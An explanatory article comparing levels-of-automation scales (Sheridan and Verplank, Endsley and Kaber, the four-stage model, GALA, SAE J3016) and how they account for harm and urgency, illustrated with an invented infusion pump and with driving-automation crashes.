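# Levels of automation and how they take account of harm and urgency

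## What a level of automation is

A level of automation is a position on an ordered scale that describes how a person and a machine divide a task. The scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic. At the levels in between, the machine may list options, recommend one, ask for permission, or act first and report afterwards. According to Inagaki (2018), in the Japanese introduction *自動化レベル* ("Automation Levels"), the idea dates from the 1970s and engineers still use it for aircraft, railways, cars and nuclear plants. A common criticism of these scales is that a level does not indicate how much harm a mistake could cause or how little time there may be to act. Anyone who sets or reviews a level for a real system has to supply that information.

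A level of automation applies to a function, meaning one piece of work that a designer can give to a person or a machine, such as detecting a fault or closing a valve. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its 2003 design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. This definition covers who does the work but not who has authority, which is the right to make the final decision on an action, whoever carries it out. A ship's captain who orders a turn has authority over it even though the helmsman moves the wheel. Similarly, a pilot who sets a heading has authority over it even though the autopilot holds it. A designer therefore has to decide which functions the machine should perform and how much authority it should have.

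### The older approach: a list of strengths

Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which functions a person performs and which a machine performs. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three traditional ways to do this. A designer can give each function to whichever performs it better, automate everything that technology allows and leave the rest to people, or automate only where a machine costs less than an operator.

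The best-known tool for comparing the abilities of people and machines is a list in *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, a report edited by Fitts (1951). Six of the list's eleven statements describe what people did better than the machines of the day: detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. The other five describe what machines did better: responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, doing routine repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and erasing it completely, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once.

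De Winter and Dodou (2011) explain in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that a designer who applies the list literally automates every function that the machine performs better and gives the operator the rest. Each function then goes entirely to the machine or to the operator, which leaves no place for an arrangement in which the machine proposes an action and a person approves it.

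The result is also static, because each function always stays with the human or machine that receives it. Inagaki uses a cockpit example to show why this fails. Pilots usually handle both the lateral and the vertical path during takeoff. They may hand the vertical path to automation in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent or landing. If the allocation were fixed, the designer could automate neither path, only the lateral, only the vertical, or both, and none of these four options would be practical. Even when people excel at a function, they may perform it badly if they are tired or short of time.

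De Winter and Dodou collect many other gaps that critics have found in the list, including safety, work under time pressure, and functions that people and machines do equally well or equally badly. They still defend the list as a rough theory of what engineers end up automating, and they point out that many of the more elaborate models proposed since then cover narrow applications or have only laboratory evidence behind them. Fitts was harsher about his own work, and in 1962 he called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". The list seems all-or-nothing when read on its own, but the 1951 report's discussion of air traffic control distinguished four possible arrangements: fully automatic control, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control, and human control with automated aids.

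### The ten levels

Most later work builds on a scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. Operators used these vehicles for search, recovery and manipulation. Steering every movement by hand was tedious and prone to error, but nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do such work alone. Practical designs fell between these two extremes, and Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten levels of automation to describe them.

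The original table ran to three pages, and later authors condensed it. Inagaki reproduces a short version that Sheridan published in 1992, and *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reprints a nearly identical one from 2000. The table below paraphrases the short version and adds a column for authority.

| Level | What the machine does | What remains for the person | Who has final authority |
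|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything | Person |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing one and acting | Person |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choosing from the shortlist and acting | Person |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Following the advice or not | Person |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | Approving or refusing | Person |
| 6 | Carries out the action when a set time has passed without a veto | Vetoing before the time runs out | Machine, unless the person vetoes in time |
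| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report | Machine |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Asking | Machine |
| 9 | Acts, and itself selects what to report | Reading whatever it reports | Machine |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing | Machine |

The steps between levels are uneven. From level 2 to level 4, the machine takes over more of the choosing at each step, while the person still decides and acts. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, so moving from 7 to 9 does not change who decides.

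Final authority passes from person to machine between levels 5 and 6. The technical difference is small, since at both levels the machine selects the action and carries it out, and the person can prevent it. But if nobody responds, the machine does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead with the action at level 6. A person at level 6 still has some authority while the veto lasts, but operators are sometimes busy, out of the room or looking at a frozen screen, and then the machine's decision stands.

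Level 6 is also the only level with a time limit, the veto window, during which a person can stop an action that the machine will otherwise carry out. The scale doesn't specify how long the window is, so two seconds and two hours both count as level 6. If the window is too short for anyone to read the message and decide, level 6 is in practice level 7 with advance notice. Other researchers have also found this part of the scale too coarse. Inagaki includes an additional level 6.5 because he and his colleagues concluded in 1998 that the scale was missing a theoretically and practically important level between the veto window and the report after the fact.

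A time limit after which the automation acts on its own is different from a deadline set by the situation. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners calls out an instruction such as "climb, climb, climb" when it predicts a mid-air collision and the pilots have not yet manoeuvred. The pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, but they may disregard the instruction if they are certain it is wrong, which is why Inagaki places TCAS at level 4. The deadline is severe, but it comes from the other aircraft, and TCAS does not fly the manoeuvre if the pilots do nothing.

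A level number in a specification is ambiguous without a description of the level, because versions of the scale differ. The FAA standard lists the ten levels from high to low, without numbers. The bottom of the scale has also changed. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* notes that the lowest levels originally described a person who does everything up to the point where the computer carries out the decision, whereas level 1 now means no assistance at all. Other scales have different levels, and many authors assign a separate level to each of four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Sheridan and Verplank set out the range of possible designs, but choosing among them requires information from outside the scale.

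### An invented infusion pump

An invented example helps to show what that information is. A hospital infusion pump feeds an opioid into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. Opioids are strong painkillers that can slow a patient's breathing and, in too large a dose, stop it. A sensor monitors the breathing. When the pump detects that the breathing has slowed dangerously, it can stop the infusion itself or leave that to a nurse.

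Stopping the infusion is one function that can be automated at different levels. At level 1, the pump gives no help, so the nurse has to notice the trouble and intervene. At level 4, the pump sounds an alarm and recommends stopping, but the nurse works the controls. At level 5, it asks for confirmation and stops the drug once the nurse presses a button. At level 6, it sounds the alarm, starts a countdown and stops the drug at the end unless the nurse cancels. At level 7, it stops the drug at once and then informs the nurse.

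If the alarm sounds while the nurse is helping another patient two rooms away, at level 5 the opioid keeps flowing until someone comes, whereas at level 6 it stops when the countdown ends. The two designs may have the same sensor, valve and alarm, and differ only in a few lines of software.

### Harm, risk and time

Whether level 5 or level 6 suits the invented pump depends first on harm potential, which is how bad the outcome can be if the action is wrong, or if a needed action is missed or late. The pump may cut off a painkiller the patient needs if the sensor slips off and the pump registers this as failing breathing. But if the patient's breathing really is failing and nobody stops the drug, the patient may die.

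Risk is a different quantity. It is the cost of an error multiplied by its probability:

risk = cost of the error × probability of the error

An error that causes 1,000 units of harm once in 1,000 operations carries a risk of 1 unit per operation. So does an error that causes 1 unit of harm every time, but the worst single outcome is a thousand times as bad in the first case. A designer who records only the risk loses that difference, so harm potential is worth recording separately. Doing so also helps early in a project, when engineers can often say how bad a failure would be long before they have data on how often it will occur.

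Judging urgency requires measuring both the time available and the time needed. Time available is the interval between the first sign of a problem and the last moment when acting still helps. For the invented pump, it begins when the patient's breathing starts to fall and ends when stopping the infusion can no longer prevent serious harm. That moment may come well before the breathing stops, because the opioid already in the blood keeps working after the pump stops. Time needed is how long a person takes to notice, understand, decide and act. For the nurse, this includes hearing the alarm, walking to the bed, judging whether the patient or the sensor is at fault, and pressing the button.

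For the purpose of setting a level, an event is urgent when the time a person needs to respond is close to or more than the time available. An event that allows ten minutes is urgent if the only qualified person is fifteen minutes away, while one that allows ten seconds may not be urgent if the operator's hand is already on the switch. The FAA standard includes this comparison in one of its rules on authority, under which automation should not be able to veto users' actions without giving them a way to override it, unless there is too little time for the user to decide.

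### The out-of-the-loop problem

Time needed depends partly on what the person was doing before the alarm. Someone who has only been monitoring is slow or unable to take over when the machine fails, which human factors engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The FAA standard explains that people cannot keep up their awareness of a system's state passively, so less active involvement can mean poorer understanding, longer response times in an emergency and, over the years, the loss of relevant skills. De Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 report containing the Fitts list already urged "great caution" about assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. The report argued that a controller needs to have understood the traffic for a short time before an emergency as well as when it begins. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems*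 (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators had very high responsibility and very little to do. In the same year, Bainbridge (1983) examined the irony of automatic control that relies on a human operator to step in under abnormal conditions. Experiments have since measured the out-of-the-loop effect. With the invented pump, a nurse who has seen the machine deal correctly with every alarm for a year may need longer to recognise the one it gets wrong than a nurse who stops infusions by hand every week. If so, a time needed that designers measured on alert, practised staff will be too short.

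## Choosing a scale and placing a system on it

The first step in setting a level is to describe the system. For the invented infusion pump, the description should record what the pump does, what the nurse does and what happens if the nurse does nothing. This record is needed to work out how much harm a mistake would cause and whether the nurse has enough time to respond. A single level number rarely describes a system adequately, because a machine can do all of one function and none of another.

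### Four stages, each with its own level

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four stages. These follow a simple account of how people process information, in which a person acquires information, analyses it, decides what to do and acts. A machine can take over part or all of any stage, so the designer chooses a level of automation for each one, and the resulting profile of four levels describes the system.

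Inagaki gives examples of how much the level can vary within a stage. At the acquiring stage, a system may display everything it detects, or highlight some items and suppress others. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, an aircraft's fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to 400 feet, or until 25 seconds after it passed the speed beyond which the pilots should continue the takeoff. The automation controls only when the pilots hear of the fire. At the analysing stage, a cockpit display can draw an arc at the point where the aircraft will begin its descent. For the acting stage, the 2000 paper uses a photocopier. The user can sort and staple the pages by hand, let the machine sort them, or let it do both.

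The table below profiles the version of the invented pump that starts a countdown before stopping the opioid. The ten-level scale describes options, recommendations and vetoes, so it fits the deciding stage best, and the labels for the other stages are rough.

| Stage | What the invented pump does | What the nurse does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Measures the patient's breathing continuously | Attaches the sensor | High |
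| Analysing information | Compares the breathing with a limit and sounds the alarm | Judges whether the patient or the sensor is at fault | Medium |
| Deciding | Selects stopping the drug and starts the countdown | May cancel before the countdown ends | 6 on the ten-level scale |
| Acting | Stops the infusion | Nothing | High |

Lowering the pump from level 6 to level 5 changes only the deciding row, which shows who has final authority. Lowering it again to level 4 also changes the acting row, which shows who does the work, although each change is one step on the ten-level scale.

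The borders between stages can be unclear. Inagaki treats working out what is going on as a kind of decision. On that view, an expert system that offers several diagnoses is at level 2 or 3 for deciding, and one that offers only the most likely diagnosis is at level 4. Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024) count interpretation and classification as analysis in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, a scheme from the human factors team at Airbus Defence and Space. The nurse's judgment about whether the sensor has slipped off could therefore go in either the analysis row or the decision row. The choice matters little as long as the function appears somewhere in the profile.

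Ruscio and colleagues also doubt that the four stages describe well what operators do. The stages may leave out the effects of experience, complacency and mental shortcuts, and they fit poorly with skilled actions that people perform without deliberate reasoning. An experienced nurse, for example, may silence a familiar alarm almost by reflex, without first analysing it and then deciding what to do. A profile can still show which work the machine does, but it is a weak guide to how the person will do the rest.

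### Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) also splits a task into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. Each of its ten levels divides these functions differently between a person and a computer.

| Level | Monitors | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
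|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
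| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The person, the computer or both can perform each of the four functions, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. The taxonomy includes ten of them, and ranking those ten in a single order involves compromises. From level 6 to level 7, the computer takes over generating options, but selecting one changes from a shared task to one the person does alone. The operator of a level 7 system must pick from the computer's menu and cannot add to it. A reviewer therefore can't infer from the numbers alone that the person does less of every function at level 7 than at level 6.

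The taxonomy suits experiments because a researcher can change who performs one function and measure the effect. Endsley and Kaber used it this way with a simulated control task. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation, compared five of its levels, from batch processing to full automation. The taxonomy is less suitable for the invented pump. Whether the pump waits out a countdown or stops the drug at once, it generates, selects and implements the action while the nurse also monitors the patient. Both designs therefore count as supervisory control, although one is at level 6 and the other at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

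### The SAE driving levels

The best-known levels outside the research literature are those for cars, which the engineering association SAE International defines in its recommended practice J3016. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text under the same title (ISO/SAE, 2021). One standards catalogue lists the ISO/SAE text as due for revision, and DIN, the German standards institute, has a project to replace it with a technical specification of the same title. In September 2026, however, a British catalogue still listed the 2021 ISO/SAE edition as current and under review.

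J3016 has six levels, from 0 to 5, based on who performs the dynamic driving task and who is the fallback when the system can't continue. The dynamic driving task is the continuous work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to it. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the driver still watches the road. At Level 3 the system also watches the road, and the driver must be ready to take over when the system requests it. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, explains that at Level 4 the user isn't expected to respond to such a request, so the system has to reach a safe condition by itself. Level 5 is the same but has no restrictions on where and when the system works. A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for, such as certain roads,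 speeds and weather.

Three rules determine what the number applies to:

- The level belongs to the feature that is engaged at the time, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 ten minutes later. SAE International carried this rule over to heavy vehicles in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025).
- The level reflects the role that the design gives each party, whatever they actually do. Someone who ignores the road while Level 1 cruise control is on still has the role of driver.
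- The levels cover only sustained driving. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, and warning systems have none because they do not drive.

J3016 covers only sustained driving automation, so it excludes some of the most urgent automation in a car. It is therefore a poor model for the pump, which acts only in an emergency.

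Even in the driving field, users of J3016 have had trouble with the borders between its levels. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the main change in the latest edition was language to clarify the difference between Levels 3 and 4. Manufacturers have since added labels of their own that are not in J3016. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes the growth of "Level 2+" and "L2++" systems, some of which let drivers take their hands off the wheel while remaining responsible for the driving. These systems are still at Level 2 because the driver must watch the road and act as the fallback, even with hands off the wheel.

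The labels matter commercially because the manufacturer is liable when a Level 3 system is driving, according to S&P Global. Regulators use the levels too. In August 2026 China released a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect in July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that these systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person. The Chinese ministry had to write that requirement separately because a system can qualify for a level without being safe. Koopman makes this point in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), warning that a vehicle that meets only the minimum for Level 2 or 3 is unlikely to be safe in practice.

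### The scales compared

The table below compares the three scales and adds the four-stage model, which a designer can combine with any of them.

| Scale | What is ordered | Unit rated | Intended use | Harm or time in the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels | How far the machine goes in choosing, acting and reporting | One elementary decision | Describing designs between manual and automatic control | Harm: no. Time: only the veto at level 6, with no length |
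| Endsley and Kaber's ten levels | Who monitors, generates options, selects and implements | A control task | Comparing divisions of work, especially in experiments | Neither |
| SAE J3016, Levels 0 to 5 | Who drives, who watches and who is the fallback | The driving feature engaged at the time | A common vocabulary for road vehicles | Harm: no. Time: driving must be sustained, but Level 3 has no response time in seconds |
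| Four-stage model | The amount of automation within each stage | Each stage of a task | Describing a design in more detail and choosing levels for it | Neither in the stages; the 2000 paper discusses the cost of errors separately |

The same number means something different on each scale. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a level 3 machine offers a shortlist; on Endsley and Kaber's, it carries out a batch of actions that a person has chosen; on SAE's, it drives the car. Saying that a system is "at level 3" is therefore useful only if the scale is named, and for SAE's J3016 the edition should be given too.

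### One aircraft system at two levels

Researchers can place the same system at different levels on the same scale. One example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on some combat aircraft. As Inagaki describes it, the computer gives a "pull-up" warning when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground. The computer does not step in if the pilot makes an aggressive avoidance manoeuvre, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the manoeuvre itself. Inagaki puts this system at level 6 on the ten-level scale, while Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens put it at level 7.

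At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the computer's action, while at level 7 the computer acts first and only reports afterwards. The cockpit warning can count as the start of a veto window, because the pilot has a short time to stop the computer from taking over, and this reading would put the system at level 6.

But a veto usually lets a person refuse an action altogether. In Inagaki's description, the pilot can prevent the computer's manoeuvre only by flying one first. If the pilot believes the warning is false and carries on straight ahead, the computer takes control. A reader who doesn't count this limited control as a veto will place the system at level 7.

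The wording allows this disagreement for two further reasons. First, the veto window has no set length, so a warning given moments before hitting the ground may or may not count as one. Second, level 6 describes what the person can do before the machine acts and level 7 describes what the person learns afterwards, so a system that warns first and reports later partly fits both. The level 6.5 that Inagaki and his colleagues proposed, at which the machine announces an action and then takes it, would be a closer match than either.

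Using another scale changes the problem but doesn't remove it. In the GALA framework, level 3 for deciding requires that the operator has "adequate time to veto", while at level 4 the operator is only informed of the decision, so someone would still have to establish whether the pilot has adequate time. Under Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, the system would probably be classed as supervisory control, but this leaves the question of the veto unaddressed. If J3016 applied to aircraft, the system would have no level, since it intervenes only for a moment.

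A specification can avoid the ambiguity by stating, next to the number, what the machine does if nobody responds, whether a person can refuse the action or only perform it first, how long the person has, and whether the person can take back control once the machine has started. The nurse using the invented pump can cancel the countdown and keep the opioid flowing, which is clearly a veto. If the button only let the nurse stop the drug sooner, the pump would work like the aircraft system, and reviewers could disagree about its level too.

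### What reviews of the taxonomies have found

Ruscio and colleagues reviewed existing frameworks before proposing their own and found the same themes in most of them, such as a gradual decrease in human involvement from one end to the other. The number of levels varies because the frameworks differ in how their categories are drawn or how detailed they are, or because they were meant for different applications and technologies. They therefore overlap a great deal, but a designer can't convert a level on one into a level on another by a simple rule.

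They also identified five limitations. Some frameworks have no place for certain functions, and one with a single dimension has no clear level for a machine that makes many of the decisions but carries out few of the actions. Levels can be so similar that even experts have difficulty assigning them. It is hard to predict from a level how people and the automation will perform together, partly because automating an action can create the new task of supervising it. Many frameworks assign work to either the person or the machine and offer little on cooperation. Finally, many do not account well for a division of work that changes during operation.

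GALA is meant to solve these problems with six levels, from 0 to 5, at each of the four stages. That allows 1,296 profiles, and the framework includes a decision tree to help analysts choose. Ruscio and colleagues demonstrate it on an arrival manager, a tool that calculates when and in what order aircraft should reach an airport. In normal traffic they rate the tool 3 for acquiring information, 5 for analysing, 2 for deciding and 0 for acting, because the controller approves the advice and gives the instructions to the crew. In heavier traffic, the rating for deciding could rise to 3 and the rating for acting to 4, while the other two stay the same.

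The example is clearer than a single number would be, but it is inconsistent. GALA's general description of level 5 is a function completely decoupled from the human, yet the controller receives the results of the arrival manager's analysis. The rating makes sense only under the narrower definition for the analysing stage, which concerns whether the operator can see or change the system's criteria. Ruscio and colleagues present GALA as an initial version that they had not yet validated. They base their criticisms of older frameworks on the literature and their team's experience of using them, which is good evidence that analysts run into trouble but doesn't show how often.

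Research on robots also often leaves "autonomy" undefined. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers that used "autonomy" or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords. In 238 of them it was only a label, as in "autonomous robot", and just 98 defined it explicitly. One paper they cite found that people trusted a robot more when it had more autonomy, and another found that people trusted it less. Kim and colleagues think both results can be true, because the first seems to concern how little a person intervened and the second how capable the robot's mind appeared.

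They also criticise scales that assume more involvement by the machine always means less by the person, so that 90 per cent for one leaves 10 per cent for the other. A swarm of drones can do a great deal on its own while its operator is also very busy, so they rate the person's and the robot's involvement separately. Most of the scales for human operators have the same weakness, since a nurse who has to check every decision of a highly automated pump may have more work than before.

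Taxonomies also tend to omit the task of taking over from the automation. In *A Taxonomy of Level of Automation in Intelligent Operational Supervisory Task*, Wang, Guo and colleagues reviewed scales for supervision and control with metro control centres in mind. They concluded that designers could hardly use the traditional scales directly to allocate functions in supervisory jobs. They treat the system's main task, the operator's interaction with the automation and the task of taking over as distinct. For the invented pump, restarting the infusion after a false alarm would therefore get its own entry, because it is a different function from stopping the infusion and may need a different level.

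### Which scale to use

The choice depends on what the description is for. The ten-level scale is the most useful for describing how much say a person has over one action, because it separates approval, veto and notification. A four-stage profile is more informative for comparing whole designs or finding where a person no longer follows the work. GALA has ready-made definitions for each stage, but it requires more ratings and produces more borderline cases. Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy is a good choice for an experiment on who should generate or select options. For a road vehicle, J3016 is almost the only option because regulators, insurers and manufacturers already use it, but emergency features will need a separate description. When a person and a machine are both heavily involved at once, two separate ratings are better than one.

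Whichever scale a team uses, it should list the system's functions before assigning any numbers and copy the exact definition of each level into the specification. Having two people place the system independently can also help. If they disagree, they may have different facts about the system, which they can check, or they may read a definition differently, which the team can fix by adding a clarifying sentence to the specification.

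For the hypothetical pump, the four-stage profile with the ten-level scale for the decision stage is enough. It separates the sensor, the alarm and the valve from the hospital's remaining choice between level 5 and level 6.

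## What a level leaves unsaid about harm and urgency

The hospital with the invented infusion pump still has to choose between level 5, at which the pump waits for the nurse's approval, and level 6, at which it stops the opioid when a countdown ends. The definitions of the two levels don't help with this choice. Critics argue from such cases that the level alone isn't enough to judge whether an arrangement is acceptable, because two systems at the same level can differ completely in how much harm a mistake does and how long a person has to correct it.

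An office computer that needs to install updates shows a countdown and then restarts unless the user postpones it. This is level 6, the same level as the invented pump. If the computer restarts at a bad moment, the user may lose ten minutes of work, and if it doesn't restart, the update can usually wait until the evening. If the pump stops the drug by mistake, the patient is in pain until the nurse restarts it. If the pump fails to stop the drug when it should, the patient may die, and the nurse has far less time to correct the mistake than the computer's user does.

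A more detailed description of the division of work would not distinguish the two machines. Both monitor something, compare it with a rule, select an action and carry it out, so their four-stage profiles could be identical. Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy would class both as supervisory control.

One such pair shows that acceptability depends on more than the level, since otherwise any two systems at the same level would be both acceptable or both unacceptable. The level is still useful, because a reviewer who knows that the pump is at level 6 can infer that the drug will stop if nobody comes, and needs this fact to work out how much harm a false alarm or a missed one would cause.

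### Testing the critique against the ten-level scale

The critique is accurate for Sheridan and Verplank's scale. None of the ten definitions mentions consequences, and the only reference to time is the veto window at level 6, which may be unrelated to how urgent the situation is. An aviation magazine on SKYbrary, a website about flight safety, prints the scale as a short list in which level 6 allows "a restricted time for human veto". A reader with only that list could classify both the pump and the office computer but would have no reason to treat them differently.

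In a paper on the STS Roundtable website, Shneiderman (2020) quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions of the scale more seriously than expected.

### The criteria in the 2000 model

The critique is wrong about the four-stage model. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers "an objective basis for deciding" which functions to automate and how far. The designer chooses a provisional level for each stage, then checks it against two sets of criteria.

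The primary criteria concern the effects on human performance:

- **Mental workload** is how much attention and effort the job demands.
- **Situation awareness** is how well the person understands what is happening.
- **Complacency** is a failure to check the automation because it usually works.
- **Skill degradation** is the loss of abilities that the person no longer practises.

The secondary criteria come next and include the automation's reliability and the cost of decision and action outcomes. Harm and urgency fall under the cost of outcomes, for which the model has three rules.

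| Situation | What the 2000 model recommends | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Errors carry little risk | High automation of deciding and acting is suitable | Little harm follows even if the automation fails and the person is slow to take over |
| A person has too little time to respond | High automation is justified | Waiting for a person would make the action too late |
| Errors carry high risk, a person has time to respond, and that person may ever have to take over | Moderate automation of deciding | Someone who has left the decisions to the machine may be unprepared to take over |

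The office computer fits the first rule. Which rule fits the invented pump depends on where the nurse is. On a night ward with one nurse for many rooms, the nurse may be unable to reach the patient in time, so the second rule supports level 6 or 7. In an intensive care unit with a nurse beside the bed, the third rule supports level 5 or lower. The pump and the possible harm are the same in both places, but the model's recommended level changes with the setting because the nurse needs more time to reach the patient on the ward.

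The third rule has two limits. It applies only if a person may have to take over, so it doesn't rule out high automation in a system that never relies on a human fallback. It also concerns only the deciding stage, so a designer can follow it and still automate sensing and analysis heavily.

Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) uses the criterion again, listing the risks of decision and action consequences as a secondary criterion alongside reliability and the ease of systems integration.

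### What remains of the critique

Harm and urgency are secondary criteria, so designers apply them late, but they can still overturn the provisional level. For example, if nobody can respond soon enough, the rule on time justifies high automation despite the effects on awareness and skill. A critic can still object to making them secondary, since it seems odd to ask whether a nurse will become complacent before asking whether the patient could die. The order matters more if a team runs out of time or patience after the first set of criteria and treats the provisional level as final.

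The order also depends on how well designers can predict human performance from a level, and some researchers doubt that they can do this well. In 2018, Kaber, who helped write the 1999 taxonomy, opened a special journal issue with a paper questioning the assumptions behind such frameworks, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. In their reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism of the evidence. They wrote that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do, which leads to a frustrating gap between prediction and observation.

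If they are right, the 2000 model starts with the criteria that are hardest to assess. A hospital can often establish the risk of death from an opioid overdose long before it can predict how complacent its nurses will become. This is a reason to consider potential harm at the start. The human performance criteria are still needed, because a complacent or unpractised nurse takes longer to respond.

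A more serious weakness is that the rules have no measures or thresholds. The paper gives no unit for the severity of an error and no value at which low risk becomes high. It doesn't assign "moderate" automation a number on the scale, and the model has no procedure for making the comparison that "too little time" requires. Two competent reviewers could therefore apply the rules to the invented pump and reach opposite conclusions. One might call the risk low because the sensor rarely fails, while the other might call it high because a failure could be fatal.

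The rules also don't separate the risk of a wrong action from the risk of a missed one. For the pump, an unnecessary stop does far less harm than a missed one. A reviewer who considers only unnecessary stops would accept high automation under the first rule, while one who considers only missed stops might reject it under the third. The rules are of little use until the designer assesses the two errors separately.

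Finally, the criteria are easy to leave out because a list of levels fits in a small box, as in the SKYbrary magazine, while the rules about risk and time take several paragraphs and depend on the four stages. According to Shneiderman, the one-dimensional scale is still widely influential despite many critiques and refinements. A specification that includes the scale without the criteria repeats the omission that the 2000 paper tried to correct.

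### The legal complaint about the driving levels

A legal version of the critique concerns cars. On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old engineer, died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla denied responsibility, saying the accident could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention, despite the car's warnings. In *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion piece in a computing magazine, Canellas and Haga (2020) reply that the design made such accidents foreseeable and that the driver was not the only one to blame.

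Canellas and Haga apply a test of legal liability to Level 2 of SAE J3016, at which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Under this test, a designer could be liable if, at the time of an accident, scientists already knew of a systematic relationship between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer had not taken. When Canellas and Haga wrote, all five fatal Tesla accidents so far had happened at Level 2. By definition, the driver at this level must watch the road, decide whether using the system is appropriate, and "immediately" perform the entire driving task whenever necessary.

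Canellas and Haga call this leftover allocation, because the car does whatever the technology can manage and the driver gets the rest. They argue that people do the remaining job badly, partly because of the out-of-the-loop problem. A driver with little to do also faces a sudden rush of work when something goes wrong, and may accept what the automation does without looking for contrary evidence. Canellas and Haga cite a survey of 1,212 owners in which many were willing to look away from the road or do other things, which suggested that they misunderstood their role.

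The critique about urgency also applies here, because a driver who takes over "immediately" would need almost no time to do so, which is unrealistic for someone who has only been monitoring. The definition makes the driver responsible for taking over but does not compare the time this takes with the time available before the car reaches the barrier. Canellas and Haga also point out that J3016 levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent, so a manufacturer can classify a feature as Level 2 without first showing that ordinary drivers can supervise it.

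In a similar crash in October 2025, a Changan car in assisted driving mode hit a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, China, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds and the car had failed to detect the trailer, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. Official investigators named the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system as the primary causes. On Canellas and Haga's view, over-reliance is a predictable result of the design, so naming it as a cause cannot settle who was responsible.

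The strong evidence that people are poor monitors supports their claim that such accidents are foreseeable. They are less convincing about the role of the levels. They cite no court that has accepted the argument, and they don't show that Tesla would have built a different car without J3016. The precautions that might have saved Huang, such as better driver monitoring or more support during a takeover, belong in the design of the car. Their case is therefore stronger against manufacturers, and against a regulator that allows such designs, than against the classification.

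### Describing and prescribing

The main defence of J3016 is that it only describes how a design divides the work, for example that the driver supervises while the car steers. On this view, it doesn't prescribe how the work should be divided, for example by setting a minimum number of seconds for the driver to take over.

The text of J3016 supports this defence. SAE International wrote the April 2021 edition to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative" and stated that it imposes no requirements on driving automation systems. In *Automated Driving*, a summary of the first edition, SAE International had already called the levels "technical rather than legal". In the September 2026 edition, which has replaced the 2021 text, it states that J3016 is "not a safety standard" and isn't intended as guidance for safe operation. It is therefore unfair to accuse J3016 of requiring unsafe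 cars, and Canellas and Haga quote a similar disclaimer themselves.

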